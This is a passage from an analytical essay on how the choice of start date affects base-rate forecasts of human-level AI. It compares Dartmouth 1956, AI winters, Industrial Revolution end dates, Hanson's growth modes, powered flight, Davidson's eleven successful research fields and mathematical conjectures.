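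None of this makes the workshop a founding moment. Penn cites Ronald Kline, who found that Dartmouth did not launch the field in the way others have described: the funder halved the money, participants dropped out, and their interests varied widely. *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kline, 2011) uses unpublished archives to trace the conference back to cybernetics and the study of abstract machines.

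The story that the 1956 Dartmouth workshop founded AI seems to have developed gradually. In the first major history of AI, published in 1979, Pamela McCorduck described a field that had grown from ten "Dartmouth pioneers" to nearly a thousand conference registrants in 1977. In a 1985 paper, Ray Solomonoff credited the workshop with starting the discipline, and in 1987 McCarthy wrote that people often cited it as the beginning of AI. The most popular AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, calls it the birth of the field. In 2006, Dartmouth College put up a plaque commemorating the "founding", and the page for its seventieth-anniversary conference in October 2026, Dartmouth's *"What Must Remain Human?" Conference*, credits the 1956 project with having "launched the field". The college has an obvious interest in promoting this story, as did the workshop's participants.

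Scholars writing around the anniversary have been more interested in questioning whether AI is one thing with one beginning than in finding a better date. *History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026) presents AI as a web of research threads that merge, change and sometimes disappear. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term refers to a coherent set of technologies. Lindquist (2026), in *Weird A.I.*, wants historians to pay more attention to the emotions that have shaped the field.

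The exact starting year hardly affects the forecast. With Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 1943 instead of 1956 lowers the chance of HLMI by the end of 2036 from 4.2% to 4.1%. The doubt about whether AI is a single field is more serious, because Davidson treats all the years since 1956 as failures to reach the same goal.

### Did the field keep its aim?

AI is usually described as having gone through "summers" of money and enthusiasm and "winters" with little of either. The American government stopped most of its funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report that justified withdrawing money from the country's leading AI laboratory, at Edinburgh. The same year, the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, the field's main funder, from paying for work without a direct military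 use.

Many accounts therefore put a first AI winter between 1974 and 1980. Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). Membership of the AI group within the main American computing society rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, much faster than membership of the society as a whole. Haigh suspects the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs.

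His figures show that the field kept growing, but not that its members were still pursuing its original goal. Lighthill opposed funding ambitious attempts to join industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain in a general science of machine intelligence, which was the part of AI closest to HLMI. He had no objection to either kind of work on its own.

The field began drifting toward narrow problems early. Grace Solomonoff notes that most of the Dartmouth participants preferred small, well-defined domains such as checkers, chess or geometry, whereas Ray Solomonoff wanted to work lightly on many problems to find out what they had in common. In the 1970s, students at MIT wrote programs for "microworlds", the best known of which could discuss only a table of toy blocks. In the 1980s, companies bought expert systems, which applied a few hundred rules from human specialists to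 one task, such as diagnosing blood infections or configuring computers. An exception was Cyc, a large project begun in 1983, in which Doug Lenat tried to give a program enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Haigh describes what he considers the real AI winter, when the market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s and a two-decade slump followed. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. Haigh warns that this picture mainly reflects America and Britain, since funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily as the slump began.

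Some senior researchers thought the field had moved away from its original goal. In 1995 Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the early mobile robot Shakey, complained that AI had shifted from programs with general human abilities to programs that performed well in one speciality. McCarthy argued the following year that slow progress and the pressure for useful results had led many people to redefine AI in ways that excluded human-level machines. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly complained that mainstream researchers were working on domain-specific problems when they should have been building general-purpose systems.

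These complaints are good evidence that most researchers were no longer working directly on HLMI, and also evidence that some still wanted to. Wang belonged to a small group who revived the original aim under the name artificial general intelligence, with a book of that title in 2007 and a regular conference from 2008. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, set out to "solve intelligence". OpenAI's founders wrote about the promise of human-level AI when they announced the organisation in 2015, and its 2018 charter focused explicitly on AGI. By the time Davidson wrote, the aim had more funding than ever before.

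It is therefore easier to argue that the field's aim has been continuous in its rhetoric than in its daily work. On his *AI History Project* page, Haigh describes a forthcoming book and says he finds very little continuity since the 1950s in AI's technologies, funders or research questions, but a constant promise of imminent revolution.

### Counting only the years of sustained effort

Davidson says his forecast takes account of the failure to build AGI "despite a sustained effort". If the effort lapsed for a time, those years should not count in full.

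The number of years to leave out depends on what counts as effort, and the table shows four possibilities. The third column uses Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success. The fourth uses the MTAIR contributors' higher baseline for a research field, with N at 44. The gaps are reconstructed, since neither source leaves any years out.

| Years left out | Failed years, 1957–2020 | HLMI by the end of 2036 (Davidson's inputs) | HLMI in 2022 (MTAIR inputs) |
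|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| The two winters as often dated, 1974–1980 and 1987–1993 | 50 | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Haigh's long slump, taken as 1988–2009 | 42 | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Everything from the cuts of the 1970s to the founding of DeepMind, 1974–2009 | 28 | 4.7% | 1.4% |

The most drastic choice discards more than half the record but raises Davidson's figure by only half a percentage point. Discarding all 64 years would raise it to 5.1%. The MTAIR figure rises by 50% in the last row because its higher baseline gives each failure more weight.

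The last row probably leaves out too much. Using it means assuming that only people who say they are building HLMI could have built it, and the history of neural networks suggests otherwise. Mainstream AI textbooks of the early 1980s omitted or dismissed neural networks. Researchers kept working on them through the slump under labels such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and that work led to the deep learning systems of the 2010s. Most of these researchers were not aiming at HLMI in any given year, but they might have come across it if it had been easy. In his notes at the end of the Dartmouth summer, Ray Solomonoff was disappointed in his colleagues but guessed that they might eventually invent a thinking machine just by working on "more and more interesting special problems".

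An expert system for configuring computers was a much less likely route to HLMI. Even if HLMI had been fairly easy to build, a team writing rules about computer parts would have missed it. A year of such work should count as some fraction of a trial, but nobody has a good way to measure that fraction.

Davidson's alternative definition of a trial, a 1% rise in the total research effort so far, solves part of the problem. When fewer people join the field, the total grows more slowly and a calendar year contains fewer trials, so a slump needs no special treatment. But the forecaster still has to decide whose work to count. Counting everyone in AI includes people who built expert systems, while counting only those who aimed at general intelligence excludes many of the people who kept neural network research going.

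A forecaster who leaves out past AI winters should also allow for another one before 2036. The figures for 2036 are based on sixteen more years of real opportunity. If a slump took up eight of those years, the 4.7% in the last row would fall to 2.4%.

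## Why is 1840 used when the goal is seen as a transformation of society?

A forecaster who uses the transformation class counts from 1840 because that is when the last such transformation, the Industrial Revolution, ended. The only other member of the class is the Agricultural Revolution. Nobody set out to cause either one, since early farmers wanted food and early mill owners wanted cheaper cloth. The forecaster therefore counts all the years since 1840, including AI winters, regardless of who was working on AI at the time. The years without another transformation are evidence that transformations are rare, even though nobody was trying to build a thinking machine in 1840.

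The reason the MTAIR contributors give for this date is that it treats each transformation as "attempted" from the end of the one before. On this view, the wait for HLMI started at the end of the Industrial Revolution, just as the wait for industry started at the end of the Agricultural Revolution.

This reason supports a narrower conclusion than the MTAIR contributors draw from it. Nobody could have built HLMI in 1850, so the years after 1840 fail the evidence test if they are counted as failures to build it. They are better evidence if they are counted as years without a third transformation of any kind, since some other invention might have sped up the world economy as much as farming or the factory did. A count that starts in 1840 therefore estimates the chance of *some* new transformation. The contributors read their 0.3% as the chance of HLMI in 2022, which assumes that HLMI will be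 the next transformation. A forecaster who gives that assumption even odds should halve the figure.

### Mechanisation as the pursuit

Another reason to start the clock in the industrial age is that mechanising human work is itself the pursuit, and HLMI would complete it. This is a narrower and better version of the argument Davidson's imagined critic makes for 5000 BC. By the 1830s, mechanised spinning had raised a cotton worker's output about 500-fold, and the power loom had raised a weaver's about 40-fold. Factory owners paid engineers to do this, and some people stated the aim in very general terms. In 1835 Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired the factories, wrote that the constant aim of improvements in machinery was to replace human labour altogether.

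But this reading doesn't support 1840 as the starting date. A water-powered silk mill was running in Derby by 1721, a cotton mill with mechanical spinning frames opened in Northampton in 1743, and James Hargreaves built his spinning jenny in 1764. If mechanisation counts as the pursuit, the pursuit was well under way by 1760, and the end of the Industrial Revolution has no special importance.

The record since then is also hard to describe as a series of failures, because engineers have mechanised one job after another. Only the last step, mechanising thought in general, was missing when Davidson's count ended. His formula does not account for partial success. Engineers also learned little from building looms about how hard that last step would be.

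A pursuit with engineers, budgets and an aim resembles the projects in the research-field class. A forecaster who adopts this reading should probably take the baseline from that class too, which in the MTAIR model is 2.3% a year instead of 0.7%. The MTAIR contributors don't mention mechanisation as a reason for 1840. The years-since-last-event reading supports their date better.

### When did the Industrial Revolution end?

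Most accounts date the Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to between 1820 and 1840. The MTAIR contributors cite no source for using 1840, but the date matches one of the oldest conventions. The economic historian Arnold Toynbee, who popularized the term with lectures at Oxford in 1881, applied it to the changes in British life from 1760 to 1840, according to John Lienhard, who writes on the history of invention.

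The other common end date, 1830, comes from the accession of William IV. T. S. Ashton's short history of 1948 opens with the changes in England between 1760, when George III took the throne, and that year. Wrigley (2015), in *The timing and nature of change in the industrial revolution*, quotes the passage as typical of what historians then believed. Ashton himself was uneasy about these dates. He thought capitalism had begun long before 1760 and matured long after 1830, and warned of "a danger in overlooking the essential fact of continuity".

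Historians have argued more about when the Industrial Revolution began than about when it ended. *The Historiography of the Industrial Revolution*, a teacher's survey of the debate, reports that W. W. Rostow dated the "take-off" into sustained growth to the 1780s, while Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole went back to the 1740s. *The Industrial Revolution*, from an early economic history of England, covers 1770 to 1840, and Hobsbawm (1968) also ends the period in 1840, in a chapter headed "The Industrial Revolution 1780–1840".

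Stopping around 1840 has some economic basis. Britain went into a recession in the late 1830s, as the markets for mechanised spinning and weaving matured. Railways and steamships were spreading, and the telegraph soon followed, but they didn't immediately produce rapid growth. By then the new methods had also reached continental Europe and the United States.

Most of the world had still not industrialised, however. Japan began only in the late nineteenth century. This is awkward for the MTAIR model, which measures the gaps between transformations in doublings of the *world* economy but starts counting from a date that historians chose for Britain.

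Rapid growth returned after 1870 with cheap steel, electricity and, later, the assembly line. Historians often call this the Second Industrial Revolution. A forecaster can treat it as the second half of one long event that ended around 1914, or as a separate transformation. Either way, the count of years without a new transformation starts at the end of this period instead of in 1840, which shortens the record of failure. Treating it as separate also adds a third member to the reference class, which raises the baseline.

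Some historians would reject any end date. Hobsbawm (1962), in *The Age of Revolution*, thought it senseless to ask when the Industrial Revolution was complete, because its essence was that revolutionary change became normal. Six years later he nevertheless put an end date in a chapter heading, which suggests that such dates are partly a convenience for organising books. John Clapham and Nicholas Crafts argued that the changes were too gradual to be a revolution at all, which would leave no last event to count from.

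The table shows what the rival dates do to the MTAIR estimate, with N kept at 143 and failures counted up to 2022.

| Count from | Reason for the date | Chance in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 | Usual start of the Industrial Revolution | 0.25% |
| 1830 | Accession of William IV (Ashton) | 0.30% |
| 1840 | End of Toynbee's period | 0.31% |
| 1914 | End of a long revolution that includes steel and electricity | 0.40% |

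The difference between 1830 and 1840 is too small to matter. Including the Second Industrial Revolution raises the estimate by less than a third, so the historians' disagreement is a smaller problem for the forecast than having so few events in the reference class.

### Why count from the end?

The MTAIR contributors don't explain why a new attempt should begin at the end of the last transformation rather than at its start. One possible reason is that the forecast is of HLMI's arrival, which would come near the start of a transformation, as the steam engine and the spinning jenny did. The forecast would then cover the time between the end of one transformation and the start of the next.

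Another possible reason is that nobody could have recognised a new transformation while the last one was still going on. If a second invention had remade society in 1800, historians would probably have described it as part of the Industrial Revolution. On this view, the years from 1760 to 1840 could not have contained a separate transformation, so they shouldn't count as failures.

A forecaster could also measure from the start of one transformation to the start of the next, which would start the clock at about 1760. This is reasonable as long as the earlier wait is also measured from the start of farming to the start of industry.

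Moving the start date from 1840 to 1760 lowers the 2022 estimate by a fifth, but most of that drop comes from counting in years. The yearly MTAIR baseline assumes 3% growth, and at that rate output would double 3.4 times in 80 years, but growth was much slower then. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson puts the doubling time of world output in 1750 at about a century, so output doubled perhaps once in the 80 years from 1760.

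The effect is smaller if everything is counted in doublings. The MTAIR baseline is about one transformation in seven doublings, and 182 years at 3% growth contain 7.8 doublings. With a start in 1840, the chance of a transformation during the next doubling is therefore 1/(7 + 7.8), or 6.8%. Starting in 1760 adds one more doubling without success and lowers the chance to 6.3%, a relative drop of about 6%. A forecaster who believes that growth brings transformations closer therefore has little reason to worry about whether to start in 1760 or 1840.

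### Davidson's ceiling

Davidson uses the same two revolutions to estimate how often transformations occur, not to set a start date. He treats that frequency as an upper limit on the first-trial probability for HLMI, since HLMI is only one possible transformation.

Davidson assumes that the chance of a transformation in a given year is proportional to the technological progress made that year, which gives ancient history much less weight. When he weights years in a similar way, using French income per head to measure progress, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts for only as much as 139 average years since 1956.

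With two transformations on record, the stricter end of his estimate gives a 1/130 chance of another in a year at the start of AI research. On a simple count, that corresponds to two transformations in 260 years of progress at the pace of that time.

Davidson says the ceiling quantifies a common objection, which is that HLMI is hard to believe in because its effects would be so large. If effects that large are rare, the forecaster should start with a low probability, and can use the history of transformations to estimate roughly how low.

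The ceiling doesn't affect Davidson's central estimate of 1/300, which is already below it. It matters more for optimists. With a 1956 start, a first-trial probability of 1/130 gives a 7.7% chance of HLMI by the end of 2036, compared with 12% for a first-trial probability of 1/50. But Davidson doesn't apply the ceiling strictly. His preferred range extends to 1/100, and he says other considerations can override any of his constraints.

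The MTAIR baseline, about 1/143 a year, is very close to Davidson's ceiling, and both figures come from two events spread over a measure of progress. But Davidson treats his figure as the maximum chance of HLMI, while the MTAIR contributors treat theirs as the chance before any failures. They then reduce it by counting the years since 1840 as failures, whereas Davidson counts failures only from 1956.

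A forecaster who combines the two approaches should avoid counting the same years twice. The 14 doublings behind the MTAIR baseline stop at the Industrial Revolution, so the years since 1840 are new evidence. If the history behind Davidson's ceiling runs up to 1956, however, it already includes more than a century without a transformation. Anyone who started from 1/130 and then counted failures from 1840 would be using that century again.

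### Hanson's growth modes

Measuring the gaps in economic doublings is an older idea. Hanson's paper, revised in 2000, describes the economy since two million BC as a sequence of growth modes, which are long periods in which output doubles at a roughly constant rate until a much faster mode takes over. In this account, most inventions help to keep the current mode going, and only a handful have started a new one.

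Hanson fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output. The first is a sum of exponential curves, one for each mode. It needed four modes, and he found the third hard to interpret because it seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry. The second model, which he prefers, lets neighbouring modes help or displace each other and needs only three.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part of output | Doublings of output |
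|---|---|---|---|
| **First model** | | | |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | More than 6.3 |
| **Second model** | | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

Output took about 250 times as long to double under hunting as under farming, but the two modes produced a similar number of doublings. In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson rounds these to nine for hunting and seven and a half for farming, and says industry had already produced a bit over nine. This similarity makes doublings look like a natural unit for measuring time.

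Hanson also suggests why a transformation might become more likely without anyone pursuing it. A new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or a larger economy may give people more chances to stumble on one. In both cases, the chance of a transformation rises with economic growth rather than deliberate effort, which is the assumption behind an event clock.

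His dates count against starting in 1840, though. They mark when a new mode overtakes the old one, and industry does so only in 1903 in the first model and 2020 in the second. If a transition ends when the new mode has taken over, the forecast should count from one of those years. In the MTAIR formula, starting in 1903 gives a 0.38% chance of HLMI in 2022, while starting in 2020 gives 0.69% because almost no time has passed.

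The forecasts for the next mode vary even more. In the preferred model, if industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1996 or 1976, but no new mode began in either year. Counting only each mode's growth while it dominates moves the dates to 2067 and 2075. The choice of what to count therefore shifts the forecast by up to a century, even with the same model and data.

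Hanson checked the models by refitting them to data that stopped in 1900. The first model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The second predicted only a 22-fold rise, mostly because it put industry's takeover in about 2060 instead of 2020, but it got industry's doubling time almost exactly right. Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates, which makes the models less useful for choosing a start date.

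Economic historians and forecasters also disagree about whether separate growth modes exist. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, by David Roodman, models economic history as a single process in which growth feeds on itself, with random slowdowns and bursts. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the Industrial Revolution looks almost perfectly on trend when growth is plotted against the size of the economy, although the group calls its analysis very crude and takes no considered view. If growth has been accelerating continuously, the Industrial Revolution was part of that trend rather than the start of a new mode, and forecasters should use the size of the economy instead of the years since 1840.

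That approach has its own difficulty, because growth over the past half-century has fallen well behind the long-run trend, as AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out. The data are also inconclusive. Hanson admits in *Testing My Growth Model* that the figures for hunters and early farmers are poor. Roodman, commenting on Ben Garfinkel's forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, complained that Hanson and almost everyone else in this literature had not systematically measured how well the models fit.

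### How much can two or three events support?

The main weakness of the transformation class is that it contains only two cases, spread over 14 doublings of the economy. If transformations arrive at a steady average rate per doubling, the usual 95% range for that rate runs from about one every two doublings to one every 58. At 3% growth, that means one every 45 years to one every 1,350 years. The MTAIR figure of 0.7% a year is within this range, but so are figures several times larger or smaller.

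The range also depends on which events are counted. People chose farming and industry after the fact because they stood out, and a slightly different standard would add the first cities or the Second Industrial Revolution. Hanson gets a third event by including the rise of human hunters, but his data begin with that event, so he still has only two completed gaps between modes.

HLMI may not belong on the list either. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) separates three levels at which AI might be transformative, because people use "transformative" for effects of very different sizes. Davidson has the opposite worry, that HLMI might have a larger impact than either revolution. He says "very few (possibly zero)" past developments had a comparable impact, so he calls the class only "somewhat informative."

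His main reply is that several weak arguments can still narrow the range of reasonable answers when each draws on a different reference class. He warns against taking his exact numbers seriously and says a reasonable person could differ from them by a factor of three or more. This is a fair defence of his ceiling, which requires only that transformations be rare. It helps the MTAIR contributors less, because they need to get both a rate and a date to count from out of the class.

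Hanson replies that the regularity across modes makes up for their small number. Hunting and farming grew output by similar amounts, and each new mode grew faster than the last by a similar factor. But with so few modes, some regularity could easily be a coincidence, and industry has already broken the pattern in his preferred model by doubling output more times than either hunting or farming did. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

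A forecaster can account for this doubt in the formula by using fewer virtual successes. Davidson recommends this when the reference classes provide little evidence about how hard HLMI is, since a forecaster who is less sure of the initial estimate should revise it faster. But using fewer virtual successes also makes the start date more important. With half a virtual success, the 182 years from 1840 to 2022 count as 364 years, and the MTAIR estimate for 2022 falls from 0.3% to 0.2%.

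## How can one rule for start dates be applied to every comparison case?

The transformation class has only two members, so it is easy to see whether a forecaster has timed both the same way. The research-field class could have dozens, and their dates come from histories written for other purposes. The forecaster must use the same rule to date the start for HLMI and for every case in its class.

The formula requires a single rule for start dates because it adds N, the expected difficulty, to n, the number of failures. The comparison cases determine N, and the start date for HLMI determines n. Adding them makes sense only if both count years from the same kind of starting point.

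The same inputs should also give sensible answers for other goals. A commenter on the forum copy of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested trying them on mind reading, or on medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson runs a similar check on about ten transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. He puts the expected number that will arrive in ten years below 0.5, and concludes that the first-trial probability should be below 1/100. If he lowered the expected number to 0.25, the limit would be 1/300. He likes the principle but puts very little trust in the numbers.

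### Powered flight, timed two ways

In 1799 George Cayley, an English landowner, engraved a design for a flying machine on a silver disc. The machine had fixed wings for lift, a separate means of propulsion, and a tail for control, which is still the basic layout of an aeroplane. The Wright brothers made the first controlled, powered flights in December 1903, so flight took 104 years, counting from Cayley's design.

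Well-funded programmes came much later. The French war ministry began paying Clément Ader to build a steam-powered aircraft in 1892, and the US War Department granted Samuel Langley $50,000 in 1898. Flight came 11 years after Ader's funding began and 5 years after Langley's grant.

Suppose flight is the only comparison case and HLMI has not been achieved by the end of 2026, 70 years after the end of 1956. If flight took 104 years, 70 years without HLMI is unremarkable. If flight took 11 years, HLMI has already taken more than six times as long, which suggests that it is a much harder problem.

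We can quantify this with Davidson's formula, using one virtual success and setting N so that the chance of success reaches 50% after the time flight took. If flight took 104 years, a forecaster in 1956 would have given a 60% chance of no HLMI for 70 years, and those 70 years of failure lower the estimated chance of HLMI per year from 1/105 to 1/175. If flight took 11 years, the forecaster would have given only a 14% chance of no HLMI for 70 years, and the estimate falls from 1/12 to 1/82. The failures change the second forecaster's estimate far more, but it still implies a higher chance of HLMI in the ten years to 2036, 11% against 5.4%.

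Only one of these calculations applies the same rule to every case. 1956 marks the start of a funded field, and the matching date for flight is 1892. Cayley had a sound design but no engine light enough to fly it, so his counterpart in computing might be Turing, with his 1948 report, or even Babbage in 1837.

| Start of flight | Start of HLMI | Years flight took | Years without HLMI by the end of 2026 | Chance of HLMI, 2027–2036 |
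|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One rule for both** | | | | |
| Funded programme, 1892 | Funded field, 1956 | 11 | 70 | 11% |
| Early design, 1799 | Turing, 1948 | 104 | 78 | 5.2% |
| Early design, 1799 | Babbage, 1837 | 104 | 189 | 3.3% |
| **Mixed rules** | | | | |
| Early design, 1799 | Funded field, 1956 | 104 | 70 | 5.4% |
| Funded programme, 1892 | Babbage, 1837 | 11 | 189 | 4.8% |

Dating flight from Cayley and HLMI from Dartmouth gives a forecast half as large as applying the funding rule to both. Almost all of the error comes from the start date for flight, because Cayley's disc and Ader's contract were 93 years apart, while Turing's report and the Dartmouth workshop were only eight years apart. So a forecaster who settles on 1956 still has to decide how to date the comparison cases, which accounts for most of the disagreement.

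The funding rule has its own problems. The sponsored attempts by Ader and Langley both failed, and the Wrights, who began in 1899, paid for their experiments with profits from their bicycle business. The Wrights also inherited a century of unfunded work, including Cayley's layout and Otto Lilienthal's glider flights, and they had the petrol engine. Sponsors often wait until a goal looks close, and the time from funding to success is then short for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. The Rockefeller Foundation, which thought theories of the brain were still at a primitive stage, may have paid for AI much earlier in its development than the French army paid for flight.

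A rule that the forecaster can apply to an unfinished case has to rely on things people could have recorded at the time, such as grants, salaries and published aims. This rules out starting every case when success first became possible, because that date can be identified only in hindsight. For flight, it was probably when engines became light enough, late in the nineteenth century, but in 1850 nobody could have been sure that the engine was the main thing missing. A forecaster in 2020 who counted from 1956 likewise could not be sure what HLMI was missing.

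Flight is about as hard to date as many other technologies. *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, a data file on the history of technologies, lists aviation milestones in 630 BC, 1783, 1810 and 1909, among others. If the start date is 630 BC, the Wrights' flight came about 2,500 years later. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer points out that Edison's light bulb came about 40 years after the first patent for an incandescent bulb, and that mass production came nearly 100 years after the first prototype. The light bulb's end date is as uncertain as its start date, since dozens of working designs existed before Edison's.

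### Davidson's eleven successes

Davidson supports his first-trial probability with 11 examples of successful research, which took a median of 75 years and a mean of 78. A supplement to his study, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists them in ten bullet points. The table reconstructs the 11 cases by splitting the DNA bullet point in two and ending the nuclear physics one with the atom bomb, which reproduces both reported averages.

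| Case | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 1895: electrons and quanta unknown | 1970: standard model complete | 75 |
| Nuclear physics | 1930: strong nuclear force unknown | 1945: atom bomb | 15 |
| Chemical elements | 1789: Lavoisier's textbook | 1871: Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| Molecular biology | 1927: role of DNA unknown | 1957: link between DNA, RNA and proteins understood | 30 |
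| Genetic engineering | 1927: role of DNA unknown | 2020: rapid sequencing, synthesis and editing of DNA | 93 |
| Antibiotics | 1900: treatments mostly folklore | 1962: most of today's classes on the market | 62 |
| Flight | 1900: no sustained, controlled powered flight | 1969: moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
| Computing | 1945: first general-purpose digital computer | 2015: over 3 billion internet users | 70 |
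| Solar power | 1881: first solar panel | 2017: 2.6% of the world's electrical power | 136 |
| Electrification | 1880: process begins in the US and Britain | 1960: process ends | 80 |
| Steam power | 1712: first commercial engine | 1860: 80% of US power | 148 |

Davidson did not use one rule for these dates. Some cases start when scientists did not yet understand something, while computing, solar power and steam start with a machine that already worked. Some cases end with a finished theory, one with a bomb, and several when adoption reached a certain level. The flight case starts a century after Cayley's work and ends 66 years after the Wrights flew.

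The 1956 date is supposed to mark the start of organised work on a stated goal, and none of the comparison dates clearly marks the same thing. Nobody in 1895 was trying to write the standard model, which describes all the known particles and every fundamental force except gravity. Nobody was trying to build an atom bomb in 1930 either, because nobody knew until the end of 1938 that uranium atoms could split. If the count starts with the Manhattan Project in 1942, the bomb took three years instead of fifteen.

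The end dates also need a rule. Ending at the first working example would be too early for HLMI, because Davidson's definition requires a machine that costs no more than a human. Ending at widespread use would be too late, because a machine could meet the definition before many people had bought it. Gross et al. (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, use a more uniform method, following a range of energy technologies from invention into the market, but a forecast of HLMI ends at roughly the point of invention.

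Davidson calls his examples an "intuition pump" and writes that he would ideally have measured how often ambitious fields succeed. His modest main conclusion is that, given what science has achieved in a few decades at a time, a serious field should get more than a 3% chance of reaching a central aim within a century. That conclusion still holds despite the inconsistent dates, but the median is less secure. Dropping the four cases that end in mass adoption lowers it only from 75 to 69 years, but redating every case by the rule that gives 1956 could lower it much further.

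### The projects missing from the list

Davidson points out that the sample is biased because all 11 cases succeeded, and he makes a rough correction. Taken at face value, a mean of 78 years suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. His conservative figure of 1/300 allows for HLMI being unusually ambitious and possibly needing thousands of separate systems, and for the chance that research succeeds less often when it aims at a fixed goal. He divides by three to account for the missing failures alone.

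The 11 successes took 860 years in total, or about one success for every 78 years of work. Dividing that rate by three implies another 1,720 years of work that led nowhere, or about 23 failed projects of 75 years each, roughly two for every success. This may be reasonable, but Davidson doesn't list any failed projects to support it.

He gives two reasons to think the bias is limited. Experts consider HLMI feasible, which they would not say of many failed projects, and a field with no prospects would probably not attract decades of sustained work. The second reason is weaker than it looks, since alchemists worked for centuries without success. Researchers may also continue working in a field because it produces other useful results, as AI did when few of its researchers were pursuing HLMI.

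Listing only successes distorts the start dates as well. Historians remember Cayley's disc because aeroplanes work. Davidson notes that leading chemists were sceptical of Lavoisier's textbook in 1789, so the book became a beginning only in retrospect. When a field dies, few people have a reason to commemorate its first meeting. The forecaster should therefore ask whether someone who did not know the outcome would have recorded the date. Dartmouth passes this test because the proposal and the grant are both on file. But the same files must contain many grants for ambitious projects that failed, and those projects belong in the reference class too.

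### Conjectures timed from the day of posing

A single rule for start dates is easier to apply in mathematics. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014. The group recorded when each one was proposed and when any were resolved, then checked for changes in 2020. Every case starts when the conjecture was proposed. That date doesn't depend on whether anyone later found a proof, so unsolved conjectures can stay in the sample.

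To include unsolved conjectures, AI Impacts used the Kaplan-Meier method, a standard method in survival analysis. Each time a conjecture is solved, the method calculates the share of conjectures open until that age that remain open, then multiplies these shares together. Suppose four conjectures have been open for fifty years and one is then solved. The share still open is 3/4. A second conjecture is unsolved but only sixty years old today, so it counts up to that age and then leaves the calculation without being counted as solved. If one of the remaining two is solved at eighty years, the share still open falls to 3/4 × 1/2, or 3/8.

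The resulting curve closely fits a constant yearly chance of resolution, with half the conjectures still open after 117 years. That works out to 0.59% a year, Davidson's figure of about 1/170.

But his formula cannot match both numbers. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/170 puts the 50% point at 169 years, because the estimated probability falls after every failure. Matching the observed 117 years requires a first-trial probability of 1/118. For a count that starts in 1956 and stops in 2020, this change raises the chance of HLMI by the end of 2036 from 6.4% to 8.1%.

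The shape of the curve also affects how much we should learn from failure. If some conjectures were much easier than others, the easy ones would be solved first and the curve would flatten. Under Davidson's formula, a third of the conjectures would still be open after 234 years, compared with a quarter under a constant chance of solution. The close fit to a constant chance suggests that knowing how long a conjecture has been open is little help in predicting whether it will be solved next year. But the sample may hide the flattening. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has solved it, and that especially hard problems may attract more notice.

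Under the same rule, the start date for HLMI is when someone first posed the problem. That could be 1950, the year of Turing's paper, or 1955, when the Dartmouth proposal stated its aim as a conjecture. Using either year instead of 1956 would barely change the forecast. However, the rule doesn't account for effort, and a conjecture can go decades without anyone working on it. Davidson also doubts that proving a theorem is much like building HLMI, so he gives this class the least weight.

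The rate also reflects how people did mathematics up to 2020. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes using AI tools to solve thousands of problems at once. A year of work with such tools offers many more opportunities than a year did in 1950, so 1/170 is no longer a good estimate of the chance that an open conjecture will be resolved next year.

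### When a success starts the clock

Records of rare events often begin with the first known example. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) explains why a forecaster should not count that example as a success.

Their rule, unlike Laplace's, also does not depend on the length of a trial. After a decade without earthquakes, for example, Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance of another if each decade is one trial, but close to 1/2 if the trials are very short.

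Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with continuous time. They assume that events arrive at a steady but unknown average rate, and choose a prior that gives the same answer whether the forecaster measures time in days or centuries. Updating that prior on the record, and adding one virtual success so that the rule still works when nothing has happened yet, gives:

chance of no event in the next t years = (T / (T + t))<sup>S + 1</sup>

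Here T is the number of years observed and S is the number of events in them. The quiet decade gives exactly one half.

The formula assumes that the forecaster chose the observation period without looking at the events. A period that starts with the first event is certain to contain at least one. "An event of probability 1 carries no information," they write, so the exponent drops from S + 1 to S. Their example is a list of three pandemics that each killed more than 3% of the world's population, beginning with the Antonine Plague in the second century. A forecaster who starts the period with that plague has only two informative pandemics.

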